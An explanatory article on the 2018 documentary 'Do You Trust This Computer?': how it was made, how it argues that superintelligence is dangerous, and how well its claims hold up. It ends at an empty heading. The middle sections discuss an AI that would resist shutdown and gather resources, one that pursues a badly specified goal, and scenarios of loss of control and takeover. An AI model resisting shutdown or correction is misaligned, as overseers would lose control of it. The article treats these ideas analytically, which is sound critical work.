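# "Do You Trust This Computer?", Chris Paine's 2018 documentary on the risks of artificial intelligence

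## What is the film, and how did it reach its audience?

*Do You Trust This Computer?* is a 2018 American documentary about the benefits and dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Chris Paine directed it and Mark Monroe wrote it. Over 78 minutes, 26 people talk about what AI could already do and what it might do next. They include computer scientists, entrepreneurs, journalists, two doctors and a television writer. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, is also among them, and he paid to make the film free to stream over its first weekend.

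Most of the film's publicity drew on the idea of superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human at nearly all mental work. None existed when Paine made the film. Musk describes "digital superintelligence" as "vastly smarter than any human on earth" and eventually smarter than everyone combined. His words come from The Film Collaborative's *DO YOU TRUST THIS COMPUTER Dialogue List* (2018), the distributor's written record of the film's speech and on-screen text. James Barrat, who wrote a book on the subject, uses a broader definition in the film that includes anything smarter than us. A machine slightly better than people at most work would meet Barrat's definition but not Musk's.

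An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, such as extinction or a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. In his *Director's Statement* of August 2018, on the film's website, Paine describes the film's biggest concern as "the existential threat posed by autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. He uses "existential" more loosely, since such weapons could kill a great many people and still leave humanity with a future.

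### Paine and the electric-car films

Paine grew up in Silicon Valley and ran technology businesses before he directed documentaries. In 1984 he and a high-school classmate founded Mondo-tronics, which sold robot parts to the public under the name The Robot Store. In 1994 he started Internet Outfitters, which became part of the online trading firm Commerce One in 2000. He is also an environmental activist and has served on the board of Friends of the Earth.

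Paine made his name with *Who Killed the Electric Car?* (2006), about the EV1, an electric car that General Motors built and then withdrew. *Revenge of the Electric Car* (2011) followed the race to bring electric cars back, with Tesla, then a start-up, competing against Nissan and General Motors. Musk is a subject of the second film. His known connection with the first is that he recommended it as an account of General Motors' failure, as Brown reports in *Elon Musk Urges People to Watch Chris Paine's A.I. Movie*. Paine and Musk promoted the 2011 film together, and WNYC's *Elon Musk* page lists a joint appearance on the New York radio station that October. They had therefore known each other for more than six years by the time Musk gave his interview about AI.

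The Los Angeles Times' *‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ lays out a scary case* (2018) described the film as far more skeptical about technological progress than its predecessors. In Paine's electric-car films, the technology was the remedy and the companies holding it back were the problem, whereas here he worries about the technology itself and who controls it. But "I don't trust my computer, but I love my computer," he told The Pitt News, a student newspaper, in its *Q&A* before a screening at the University of Pittsburgh.

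### Making the film

Paine has given two accounts of the film's origin. In Cinetic Media and Papercut Films' *Press Kit Do You Trust This Computer* (2018), he says that about three years earlier he plugged his phone into his laptop and was prompted to say whether he trusted the computer. Despite his "enthusiasm for tech", he realized that his answer was no. He told The Pitt News that he had been reading the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings about superintelligence. At first he thought the danger seemed unlikely and wondered what Hawking was nervous about.

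The two stories are broadly compatible, since the phone message gave Paine his title and the theme of trust, and Hawking gave him the larger question. Paine says he already knew about the privacy complaints against Google, but had not understood superintelligence or how precisely algorithms could target people with political messages. He came to think that the technology "could accidentally overwhelm us" and that the public should have a say in how it developed. Hawking is not among the interviewees. He died in March 2018, three weeks before the premiere, and the film closes with a dedication to him.

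Paine told The Pitt News that getting AI researchers on camera was "by far the hardest part", because people on seven-figure salaries had little time and did not want to look overly cautious while governments were putting so much money into their field. He thought women had more to lose than men, because those who had made their way into a mostly male profession did not want to be known as troublemakers. Three of the 26 interviewees are women.

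Most of the people who agreed to talk believed in the technology and had built careers on it. Paine asked them whether anything concerned them or whether it was all hype, and they admitted they were a little concerned. That question is a good way to get candid remarks from insiders, but it is much less reliable for finding out how worried the field was, because almost anyone can name a worry when asked and the director chooses which answers to keep.

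Paine recorded hundreds of hours of interviews and spent a year cutting them down. His collaborators knew how to make documentaries for a large audience. Monroe had written *The Cove* and *Icarus*, which both won the Academy Award for best documentary, and the editor, Paul Crowder, had worked on several films about musicians. When the Pittsburgh interviewer mentioned finding the film on YouTube, Paine replied that he had made it for the theater and that its sound mixer, Chris Jenkins, had won an Oscar for *Mad Max*. Paine called the film a "mash-up of sci-fi and technology".

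The film has no narrator. Paine cuts between interviews, news footage and scenes from *The Terminator*, *2001*, *WarGames* and *Ex Machina*. At three points he questions members of the public, asking in turn whether they love their computers, whether they trust them, and whether a robot could be conscious. The subject changes every few minutes, moving from search engines and self-driving cars to job losses, surgical robots, androids and drones, and later to the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010 and Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used personal data to target voters. The main discussion of superintelligence comes in the fourth of five reels and fills about four of the 35 pages in The Film Collaborative's dialogue list. At one screening Paine said that the subject might have suited a series better, according to a blog review, Katherants' *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2019).

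### The people on screen

The Film Collaborative's page for *Do You Trust This Computer?* lists all 26 interviewees in its credits. GeekWire, a technology news site, and ROCO Films' page for the film identify many of the best-known ones by their work around 2018.

| Interviewee | Work | Main subjects in the film |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX | Superintelligence, Google's AI company DeepMind, merging with AI |
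| Jonathan Nolan | Co-creator of the television series *Westworld* | Science fiction, Facebook, elections |
| Stuart Russell | Computer scientist at Berkeley and textbook author | Autonomous weapons, AI with badly chosen goals |
| Max Tegmark | Physicist at MIT, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute | Machine learning, losing control of AI |
| James Barrat | Author of *Our Final Invention* | The race to human-level AI, lost jobs |
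| Andrew Ng | Co-founder of Google Brain, a research project on neural networks | How neural networks learn |
| Rana el Kaliouby | Co-founder and chief executive of Affectiva | Software that reads emotions from faces |
| Hiroshi Ishiguro | Roboticist at Osaka University | Erica, a humanlike robot |
| Shivon Zilis | Director at OpenAI | Medicine, robots, links between people and AI |
| Eric Horvitz | Computer scientist at Microsoft Research | Road safety, the long-run future of AI |
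| David Ferrucci | Developer of IBM's quiz-playing system Watson | How machines handle language |
| Jerry Kaplan | AI specialist at Stanford | Personal data, pricing, financial markets |
| Michal Kosinski | Researcher at Stanford | Personality profiles from online data |
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor and futurist | Extending human intelligence |

Musk's name drew viewers to the film, but Nolan has more than twice as many speaking turns as Musk in the dialogue list, and more than any of the scientists. Much of the commentary on Facebook and the 2016 US election comes from Nolan, a screenwriter with no special knowledge of either subject, though he is articulate and often careful to add "allegedly" or "if we believe the hype".

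The Peter Singer in the credits is almost certainly P. W. Singer, a strategist at the Washington think tank New America, rather than the Australian moral philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*. In the film, he talks about military drones, of which he says the United States had more than ten thousand, and about how quickly attitudes to submarine warfare changed after Pearl Harbor. This is P. W. Singer's field, and the books on New America's *Peter Warren Singer* page include *Wired for War*, a study of robotics and conflict.

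### A premiere and a free weekend

The film premiered on Thursday, 5 April 2018, at the Regency Village Theatre in Westwood, Los Angeles. Digital Trends' *Documentary ‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ free to stream* (2018) places the premiere at Laemmle's Monica Film Center in Santa Monica, but that appears to be a mix-up. The press kit lists the Westwood theatre for the premiere and the Monica for the ordinary run that followed, and a later listing, What Not to Doc's *In Theatres* (2018), also gives Westwood.

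That night the production companies announced that Musk would pay for free streaming from the film's website. BroadwayWorld's *DO YOU TRUST THIS COMPUTER Documentary Now Streaming Online for Free* (2018) reports his explanation that AI would affect people's lives in ways they could not imagine, "some scary, some good", and that he thought it important for many people to see the film. The announcement does not include the amount he paid. His announced contribution was to the film's distribution, and he has no production credit. Paine and Tiffany Asakawa were the executive producers.

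Early on Friday, Musk told his 21 million Twitter followers that "nothing will affect the future of humanity more than digital super-intelligence" and linked to the film. He then posted a line from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, "You are my creator, but I am your master". Ducharme (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, called the comparison opaque. The dialogue list gives the same line as the film's opening title, so the comparison may have been clearer to anyone who followed the link.

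According to the announcement, the offer ended at midnight on Saturday, but according to Musk's tweet and GeekWire, it ran through Sunday. Viewers watched on the video site Vimeo, and after the weekend they had to rent or buy the film.

On Saturday Musk tweeted that the film had reached 5 million views in 36 hours, as Slashdot's *Elon Musk Is Paying For Free Streaming of a New Documentary* (2018) reported. This is the only viewing figure in circulation, and it comes from the man who paid for the streaming, though it may well be accurate, since he was in a position to ask. A count of views can include people who did not watch all 78 minutes, whether they chose to leave or had technical problems, like the Slashdot reader who wrote that the stream had frozen at about the nine-minute mark. Five million is best read as a rough measure of how many times people opened the film, which is still a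 very large number for an independent documentary in its first two days.

The timing helped the film reach its audience, because news had broken only weeks before that Cambridge Analytica might have harvested the data of 87 million Facebook users. Brown connected the film with both that story and Musk's warnings.

### Cinemas, festivals and classrooms

The film had a wider release that summer, opening in cinemas on 17 August and digitally on 21 August. Cinema Village's *DO YOU TRUST THIS COMPUTER?* lists it in New York. The dialogue list, dated 15 June, is labelled "Theatrical Cut", so cinema audiences may have seen a slightly different version from the one people streamed in April.

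By then the film was being publicly described in different ways. For Musk it was about superintelligence. *Do you trust your computer?* (Bramesco, 2018), a Guardian article published the day before the cinema opening, began with the reader's phone or laptop and how much information it holds about its owner. Paine's statement of the same month concentrated on Cambridge Analytica, facial recognition in China, automation and, above all, autonomous weapons. The film is broad enough to fit each description, and people's expectations must have depended a good deal on who had told them about it.

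The film played at CinemAmbiente, an environmental film festival in Italy, where it won an audience award, and at the Napa Valley Film Festival in November. Paine also took it to universities, including Pittsburgh, where he joined several professors for a discussion after a screening in the law school. ROCO Films took on the educational and international rights, and offers schools and other groups a DVD for classroom use, a 72-hour link for online screenings or continuing access for a whole institution.

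## How does the film argue that superintelligence is dangerous?

The film turns to superintelligence late, after covering Google and personal data, machine learning, lost jobs, humanlike robots and autonomous weapons. It then covers a brain operation, whether a machine could be conscious, and Facebook and the 2016 election. The closing minutes are mostly about merging with machines.

Russell, Barrat, Tegmark and Musk each give part of the case that superintelligence is dangerous, and Paine combines the parts in the edit. The argument runs roughly as follows. People dominate the planet because they are intelligent. Machines are matching them at one skill after another, and researchers will not stop at human level. A machine far more capable than any human could do enormous harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. Preventing this might take decades, so the work should start now, even if superintelligence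 is a long way off.

### Intelligence and power

The discussion starts at a private dinner of the Future of Life Institute. The journalist John Markoff says that worried technologists funded the institute. Musk was one of them, and GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) records that he gave it $10 million to pass on to researchers. Russell tells the guests that humans owe everything they have to their intelligence, not to big teeth, claws or muscles.

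The philosopher Nick Bostrom made much the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014), a well-known book on the subject. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide to do. If machines came to surpass us in intelligence as we surpass gorillas, our future could depend on them in the same way.

Russell is right that intelligence matters a great deal, but a single clever human is not very powerful. Our power comes from language, tools, institutions and centuries of accumulated knowledge. An AI trained on human writing would start with much of that knowledge, and its owners could run thousands of copies at once. Its power would also depend on what people had connected it to. *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), by the computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz (who is interviewed in the film), imagines an AI with access to financial markets, weapons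 or machines for making biological molecules, and notes that it "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

### From Atari to the "last invention"

Russell cites a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games as evidence that machines are catching up. The system started with no knowledge of objects or time and learned only from the screen image and the score. He asks the diners to imagine a newborn baby that could play 40 games at a superhuman level by late afternoon. Markoff cites DeepMind's victories at the board game Go. The blogger Tim Urban adds poker, and concludes that AI may be slow to pick up a new skill but is "unstoppable" once it has learned it.

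Kaplan (2017) had already criticized this kind of reasoning in *AI's PR Problem*, pointing out that the program that won at Go was not a refined version of the one that had beaten the world chess champion. Engineers had built different tools for different tasks, so a list of victories did not show that any one system was growing smarter. This is a good objection to Urban's list but a weaker one to Russell's example, in which the same learning method worked on dozens of games. It has also become less convincing now that a single model such as ChatGPT or Claude can translate, write software and do mathematics.

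Barrat argues that researchers will go on to superintelligence, because they will not say "okay, let's stop research" when they reach human-level AI. Tegmark then calls superhuman AI "the last invention we ever have to make", without mentioning that the phrase is more than fifty years old.

The film's argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Bostrom developed the idea in his book, and it remains central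 to the debate. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critical article, traces two recent warnings of disaster to the same reasoning in Good and Bostrom.

People who quote Good often leave out his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat includes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book, where he also describes finding a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998. Good's paper had opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In the note, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make a machine takeover impossible to prevent. "He thinks we are lemmings," Good wrote of himself. Unfortunately, the film includes none of this, although it interviews Barrat.

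Barrat's claim on screen is more modest than Good's theory because it assumes only that people will continue their research, not that machines will improve themselves faster and faster. Dietterich and Horvitz thought an intelligence explosion ran counter to what computer scientists knew about computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem takes. They conceded that nobody had studied the question formally and that self-design might still bring "significant jumps" in ability. Such limits also apply to human brains, and there is no particular reason to think they would hold machines to our level.

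People could choose to stop or slow down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has reprinted a statement in which chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ask the US government to support an international effort to find ways of pacing automated AI research. In the film, Barrat expects the people around the first superintelligence to be too excited to anticipate trouble. He seems to have been wrong about their state of mind, but they do not yet have the tools to slow down, and the research is continuing without them.

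### Harm without malice

Russell asks the audience to imagine giving a machine the goal of curing cancer, then finding that its method conflicts with many other things they care about. He doesn't specify the method, but the machine might, for instance, run dangerous experiments on people without their consent. Musk then says that AI "doesn't have to be evil to destroy humanity", and compares it to road builders, who don't hate ants but will destroy an anthill that is in their way.

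Musk's comparison closely follows one Hawking made while answering readers' questions on Reddit, which CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* reported in October 2015. In Hawking's version, the ants live where someone wants to build a hydroelectric project. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduced the answers on the Future of Life Institute's website. Some of Tegmark's lines in the film resemble them, including his call to replace "undirected intelligence" with "beneficial intelligence". Hawking was on the institute's scientific advisory board, so he may have picked up the wording there.

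The cancer cure is a better example than the anthill, though less memorable. People would design the AI and choose its goal, whereas the ants did not design the road builders or choose the route. In Russell's example, people could still be harmed because they asked for something they did not quite want. Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation", when an AI satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its designers never intended.

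Dietterich and Horvitz compared such cases to the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 mph and endanger pedestrians. As a remedy, they proposed an AI that works out what people mean and stops to ask when it should. Kaplan made a similar argument in Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the transcript of a public talk. He said that if self-driving cars keep running people over, the engineers have a bad design and should fix it.

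The forum post *(misleading title removed)* fairly replies that Dietterich and Horvitz hardly engage with the idea that superintelligence makes control a different and harder kind of problem. Engineers can recall a dangerous car, but a superintelligence might foresee a recall and prevent it. It might also understand what people meant and still pursue the goal it actually had.

Kaplan argues that a machine would not resist, because machines have no ambitions. They are not coming for us, he wrote, "because there is no 'they'". Hawking had addressed this objection on Reddit, citing the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a machine that keeps running and has plenty of resources. For example, a machine cannot finish curing cancer if someone switches it off. A very intelligent AI would therefore probably try to keep running and secure resources, whatever its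 goal was.

The biggest gap in the argument as Paine presents it is that nobody in the film explains Omohundro's point. Without that explanation, a viewer can reasonably think that the answer to a misbehaving cancer machine is to unplug it. Near the end, the data scientist Sean Gourley says this would be hard because the system would be spread across the planet and the solar system, but he does not suggest that it would try to stop us.

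The clips from *The Terminator* do not help the film's argument either, because they show malicious robots, and Musk says AI does not need to be malicious to be dangerous. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses the takeover scenario partly as a persistent theme of science fiction. In the film, Singer answers this kind of objection with the example of Arthur Conan Doyle, who wrote fiction about submarines blockading civilians. The Royal Navy laughed at him, but he turned out to be right. The example does not show that AI is dangerous, only that an idea found in fiction can also be true.

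### Why start now?

Tegmark admits that it is tempting to ignore superintelligence because it may be decades or a century away. Russell replies that on 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most famous nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from atoms. Leo Szilard, a younger physicist, read this the next morning, was annoyed, and soon worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. Russell says superintelligence might likewise be only three or four breakthroughs away. Tegmark adds that if learning how to keep AI beneficial will take 20 years, people should start today rather than at the last second.

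Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, objects to comparisons between AI and nuclear chain reactions because researchers are not piling up "Smartonium" that will explode once there is enough of it. This objection doesn't apply to Russell's story, which is about how badly experts can predict breakthroughs, not about how AI works. But it is only one story, and experts can also expect breakthroughs too soon. Kaplan often recalls that the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, expected significant progress from a single summer's work.

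Rutherford's mistake is therefore a reason to distrust all confident predictions, including Musk's. Besides giving us "five years", Musk says he is "one hundred percent" sure that superintelligence will arrive in his lifetime. On Reddit, Hawking had asked people not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure whether it would happen in their lifetime. Tegmark's argument is better because it doesn't depend on a date. Anyone who thinks that superintelligence is possible within a few decades, and that making it safe could take as long, has reason to start working on safety now.

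Ng disagreed. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought both might be serious problems in hundreds of years. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported the same comparison, and Lynch (2017) heard it again at Stanford's business school. Ng worried about jobs instead, and he thought talk of evil robots distracted people from that problem.

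Part of this objection does not apply to the film's argument, since neither Musk nor Russell supposes that AI would need to be evil or conscious to be dangerous. The remark about timing is more serious. Ng also said that even if the danger was real, he did not know how to work on it productively so far in advance, and Szilard's story does not address this problem. Tegmark assumes that there is something useful to do, and the researchers who received Musk's $10 million presumably thought so too.

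In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), Ng still describes takeover scenarios as closer to science fiction than science, and accuses AI companies of using such fears to burden competitors with regulation. Others have become more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

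### What the interviewees had said elsewhere

The film leaves out Andrew Ng's comparison of fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng appears only to explain neural networks, describe how one learned to recognize cats, and warn young radiologists about their careers. Paine leaves it to Tegmark and Russell to raise the objection that superintelligence is far away, and they raise it in order to answer it, although Ng could have defended it.

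The film's treatment of Kaplan is more misleading. He calls machines "natural psychopaths" and says they will "relentlessly pursue" any goal we give them. This sounds like support for Musk because it comes soon after the discussion of superintelligence. But in his 2016 talk, Kaplan said the superintelligence argument was "not really a problem" and that nothing like superintelligence would happen in the way people described. By "psychopaths" he probably meant that machines have no feelings, which was one of his reasons for not fearing them.

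In the film, Horvitz compares the AI of 2018 to the Wright brothers' first flight. Jumbo jets followed about 65 years later, and he expects some machines to be "beyond human control" after a similar interval. He doubts that worrying about it will help. Yet in early 2015 he had said of losing control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen", according to the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*.

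Horvitz used the Wright brothers again in a 2017 Microsoft Research podcast, this time to illustrate what patient work can achieve. He also described a meeting he had helped organize that February, where about 50 experts wrote down their worst fears about AI step by step. One team then defended each scenario while another attacked it. He joked that if there were dangers nobody could solve, people should enjoy themselves while they could, but he was optimistic. The film includes the joke but leaves out his optimism. Horvitz did take the danger seriously, and he signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

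### Merging with AI

Musk offers two remedies near the end. The first is for people to join with AI. "I could be wrong," he says, but people will have to "either merge with AI or be left behind". He says AI must not be "the Other" and "must be Us". Zilis explains that the obstacle is how slowly we send information out. Our eyes take in a lot, but we can only reply by speaking or typing. A faster connection would let AI add to our abilities instead of working apart from us.

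Bostrom had doubts about this in *Superintelligence*. He argued that the eyes already deliver information faster than the brain can make sense of it, so most of the delay is in the thinking. Zilis is talking about output, where a better connection might help more. But even a very fast connection would not give the AI good goals. If the machine did nearly all the thinking, it is hard to see why the human would stay in charge. You would also want to be confident that an AI was safe before attaching it to your brain, which would require solving the main problem first.

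El Kaliouby gives the much less drastic example of her phone, which remembers numbers so that she does not have to. Most people would be happy with that sort of partnership, but we can learn little from it about living alongside something "vastly smarter than any human on earth".

### Democratized AI and the "immortal dictator"

Musk's other remedy is to spread AI widely. The least scary future he can think of is one in which "we have at least democratized AI", because a company or small group with a "god-like" superintelligence could take over the world. He adds that a human dictator eventually dies, but an AI would become "an immortal dictator from which we could never escape".

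Musk's warning about a dictator starts with people who own an AI and ends with an AI that rules by itself. The first danger is concentration of power, in which whoever owns the most capable AI comes to dominate everyone else. The second is loss of control, in which an AI pursues its goal in ways that people can no longer correct or stop. A regime could concentrate power without losing control if its AI faithfully carried out its founders' wishes long after they were dead.

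Spreading AI widely is a sensible answer to concentration of power, because no single owner can easily dominate the rest if many people have similar systems. But this works only if nobody gets far ahead, and in Good's intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough to make everyone else's AI irrelevant. Hawking raised a related worry on Reddit about who would own the machines, since their wealth could give everyone a life of leisure or leave most people miserably poor.

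Spreading AI among many developers does not solve the problem of losing control of it, and could make that problem worse. In the film's analogy of road builders destroying an anthill, the ants are no safer with a hundred builders than with one. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that sharing source code and research could tighten the race to build advanced AI, so that no developer could win while using safety measures that slow its work or reduce performance. It considers openness about safety methods and developers' goals much more likely to help. I. J. Good had also blamed competition when he changed his mind about ultraintelligent machines in 1998.

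Musk's supporters could reply that many AIs would keep one another in check. That might work if people controlled most of them and the dangerous ones were not much more capable than the others, but it is less reassuring for weapons. Earlier in the film, Russell warns that "you only need one person" to write a little program that has autonomous weapons kill large numbers of people, which is a strong argument against giving everybody the most dangerous capabilities.

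### Superintelligence and the misuse of data

In *Do You Trust This Computer? documentary review*, published in August 2018, the critic MaryAnn Johanson complains that Paine seems to conflate an AI that surpasses humans with the abuse of personal data by companies such as Cambridge Analytica. She accepts that the two are connected, since AI learns from data and could learn to manipulate people, but thinks the connection "never quite gels".

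Nolan says we worry about a superintelligent "master chess player", but AI "won't have to actually be that smart" to have massively disruptive effects. Paine puts this just before the material on Facebook and the election, and quotes it again in his *Director's Statement*. Dietterich and Horvitz would agree with Nolan, but his claim is different from the claim that superintelligence is dangerous, and it could be true even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Strict privacy laws might have stopped Cambridge Analytica, but they would do little about a machine with a badly chosen goal.

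Kosinski comes closer to a real connection when he describes Facebook's news feed. The company gave its AI the task of keeping people engaged, and the AI succeeded without understanding what it was doing to their view of the world. This is a small-scale version of Russell's cancer example, with a system that exists. It would have introduced superintelligence well, but it comes about six pages later in the dialogue list, and Paine soon moves on to Cambridge Analytica, where people deliberately used the technology to influence voters.

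Paine also seems to conflate two open letters. Over news reports of the July 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, Tegmark says that "this open letter" asks researchers to redefine the goal of their field. That sounds like an earlier letter from that year, which recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial". People often mix up these dangers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for everything from people using AI as a weapon to systems escaping human control.

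Russell's argument about autonomous weapons, which were Paine's "biggest concern", does not depend on superintelligence. A weapon needs only narrow competence to recognize a target and fire, and Russell thought in 2018 that such a weapon was "a very easy step from here".

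## How accurate were its claims, and how have its forecasts turned out?

Paine supports the argument about superintelligence with examples from real companies, and the most alarming one concerns Google.

### DeepMind and Google's servers

Musk says in the film that DeepMind's AI has "administrator-level access" to Google's servers to save energy in the data centers. He calls this a possible "Trojan Horse", because "with a little software update" the AI could take over all of Google's systems and look at everybody's data. GeekWire quoted the takeover line in April 2018, so it was already in the version streamed that weekend.

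DeepMind did use AI in Google's data centers, but for cooling. In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) describe training neural networks on records from thousands of sensors, including temperatures and pump speeds. Some networks predicted how efficiently the building would use energy. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to ensure that the system's recommendations would not push the equipment past its limits. When they tried the system at a working data center, the energy used for cooling fell by 40%.

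At that stage the AI only made recommendations, which Google's staff carried out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that a newer version was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it receives a snapshot of the sensors and sends back new settings. The data center's own control system checks these against a separate set of limits, and the operators can switch the AI off at any time. DeepMind published this on 17 August 2018, the day the film opened in cinemas, but its performance graph starts in September 2017. An AI was therefore probably running some of Google's cooling by the premiere, and Musk was right about that much.

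Neither account mentions access to the servers' contents, and an AI can adjust a pump without reading anyone's email. The AI could perhaps have done damage by letting the servers overheat, which is a good reason for the precautions. But Musk's claim requires that it could also reach the data on the computers, and he gives no evidence of that. He may have known something that DeepMind did not publish, since a company blog does not list every software permission. On the public evidence, though, his claim is unsupported and probably wrong.

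Musk also leaves it unclear who would be taking over. He starts with the AI and ends with "they can do anything", which sounds more like the people at DeepMind. Google already owned both DeepMind and the servers. Musk was hardly neutral. He had co-founded the rival lab OpenAI, and he complained in a 2016 email, quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

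DeepMind does not seem to have answered the claim publicly. The closest thing to a reply is in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018), a New York Times article published two months after the premiere. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, considered both Musk's views on AI and Zuckerberg's much more relaxed ones extreme, but he was talking about the dangers of AI in general, not about Google's servers.

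### Atari, Go and poker

Musk also says that DeepMind's system "can win at any game" and already beats all the original Atari games, which was not true in 2018. DeepMind's early system did very badly at games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to explore for a long time before scoring. The company had no single program that could beat its human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari test until 2020.

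The film is more accurate about Go, although it overstates the surprise. Nolan recalls old newspaper articles predicting that computers would need a hundred years to master the game. But according to Metz, by the time DeepMind succeeded, leading researchers thought the feat was about a decade away.

The film moves straight from Go to poker, and Urban does not mention who built the winning poker program. The program, Libratus, had nothing to do with DeepMind. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* credits it to the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm and his student Noam Brown. In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days and finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips.

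Urban says Libratus took seven days to start "demolishing the humans", which is about right. Its lead was $459,154 after nine days and 49,240 hands (Spice and Allen, 2017, *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*), and it won chips about twice as fast over the remaining hands. But Libratus played a two-player version of poker, so Urban overstates its ability when he calls it "the best poker player in the world".

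Nobody in the film credits DeepMind with the poker win, but Paine cuts straight from the poker to Musk's warning about Google's servers, which makes Google's AI seem far more versatile than it was. Johanson's review describes DeepMind as the best Go player and the best poker player on the planet, with access to Google's servers as well. She also came away believing that AI-driven robots were performing routine operations, although the film shows surgeons controlling the robot and Zilis says that such machines often have little intelligence. If a professional critic made these mistakes, many other viewers probably did too.

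### Cambridge Analytica, Trump and Brexit

Nolan says that Cambridge Analytica "allegedly uses AI to push through" both Brexit and Trump's election. He adds that, "if we believe the hype", these events are connected to software "created by a professor at Stanford", and Paine cuts to Kosinski. Nolan's hedges are fair, but viewers are more likely to remember the accusation. A few months later, Paine's *Director's Statement* referred without hedging to "election tampering by companies like Cambridge Analytica".

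The fullest official account of what Cambridge Analytica did came from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, which began investigating in 2017 and sent Parliament its final findings in October 2020. ICO (2020) found that the company had not been involved in the Brexit campaign beyond some early enquiries about data from UKIP, a party that wanted Britain to leave the European Union. In an annex, the ICO added that the company seems to have done a limited amount of analysis of UKIP's membership data for the campaign group Leave.EU. The company's Facebook data was about American voters and could not have been used for Brexit.

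Byline Times (2020) complained that the letter was limited in scope and that newspapers had misreported it as clearing the Leave campaigns of all wrongdoing. The complaint is reasonable, and the regulator had already fined two of those campaigns for breaking data or marketing rules. But the film was still wrong about Brexit. Even the Byline Times article does not support Nolan, as it says that informed investigators had never accused Cambridge Analytica of working with the campaigns in the referendum.

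The link with Trump is harder to judge. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, made a personality-quiz app that about 300,000 Facebook users installed, and it also collected data on their friends. Kogan used people's "likes" to predict their personalities. Cambridge Analytica then matched his results for about 30 million Americans to voter records, using names, birth dates and locations, and gave each person scores for traits such as party loyalty. A campaign could use those scores to target advertisements at groups of similar people.

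The regulator suspected that campaigners had used some of this data in the 2016 presidential election, but could not establish which data went into which campaign. The technology was fairly ordinary, and most of it came from freely available software. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not been used to build the models. Some of the company's staff were skeptical. In the film, its chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasts of having four or five thousand data points on every American adult. The regulator thought a similar claim in the company's marketing might be exaggerated.

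The regulator did not try to measure whether any of the advertisements changed votes. Nolan argues that elections are "a marginal exercise", so even a crude AI could make a difference. Trump won in 2016 by fewer than 80,000 votes across three decisive states, so a very small effect could have been enough, but it would have been almost impossible to detect. The claim about Trump is therefore possible but unproven.

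Kosinski did not create Cambridge Analytica's software. In 2013, while at Cambridge, he published a paper with two colleagues that showed Facebook likes could reveal psychological traits. The University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre's *Statement on politics* reports that Kogan formally assured the university that he had not passed on any of Kosinski's data, models or software, and would not. Kogan's word is not the best evidence, but the regulator also traced the data to Kogan's own app. Kosinski says on his website that he was behind the first press article to warn about Cambridge Analytica, in 2015.

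The film lets Kosinski reply at once that he had warned in 2013 about what such companies could do. It then gives him too much credit when the journalist Hannes Grassegger says that Kosinski gathered the largest dataset ever on how people behave on Facebook. According to a 2016 article on Grassegger's website, the data came from an app that another student, David Stillwell, had launched about a year before Kosinski joined him.

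### "We have five years"

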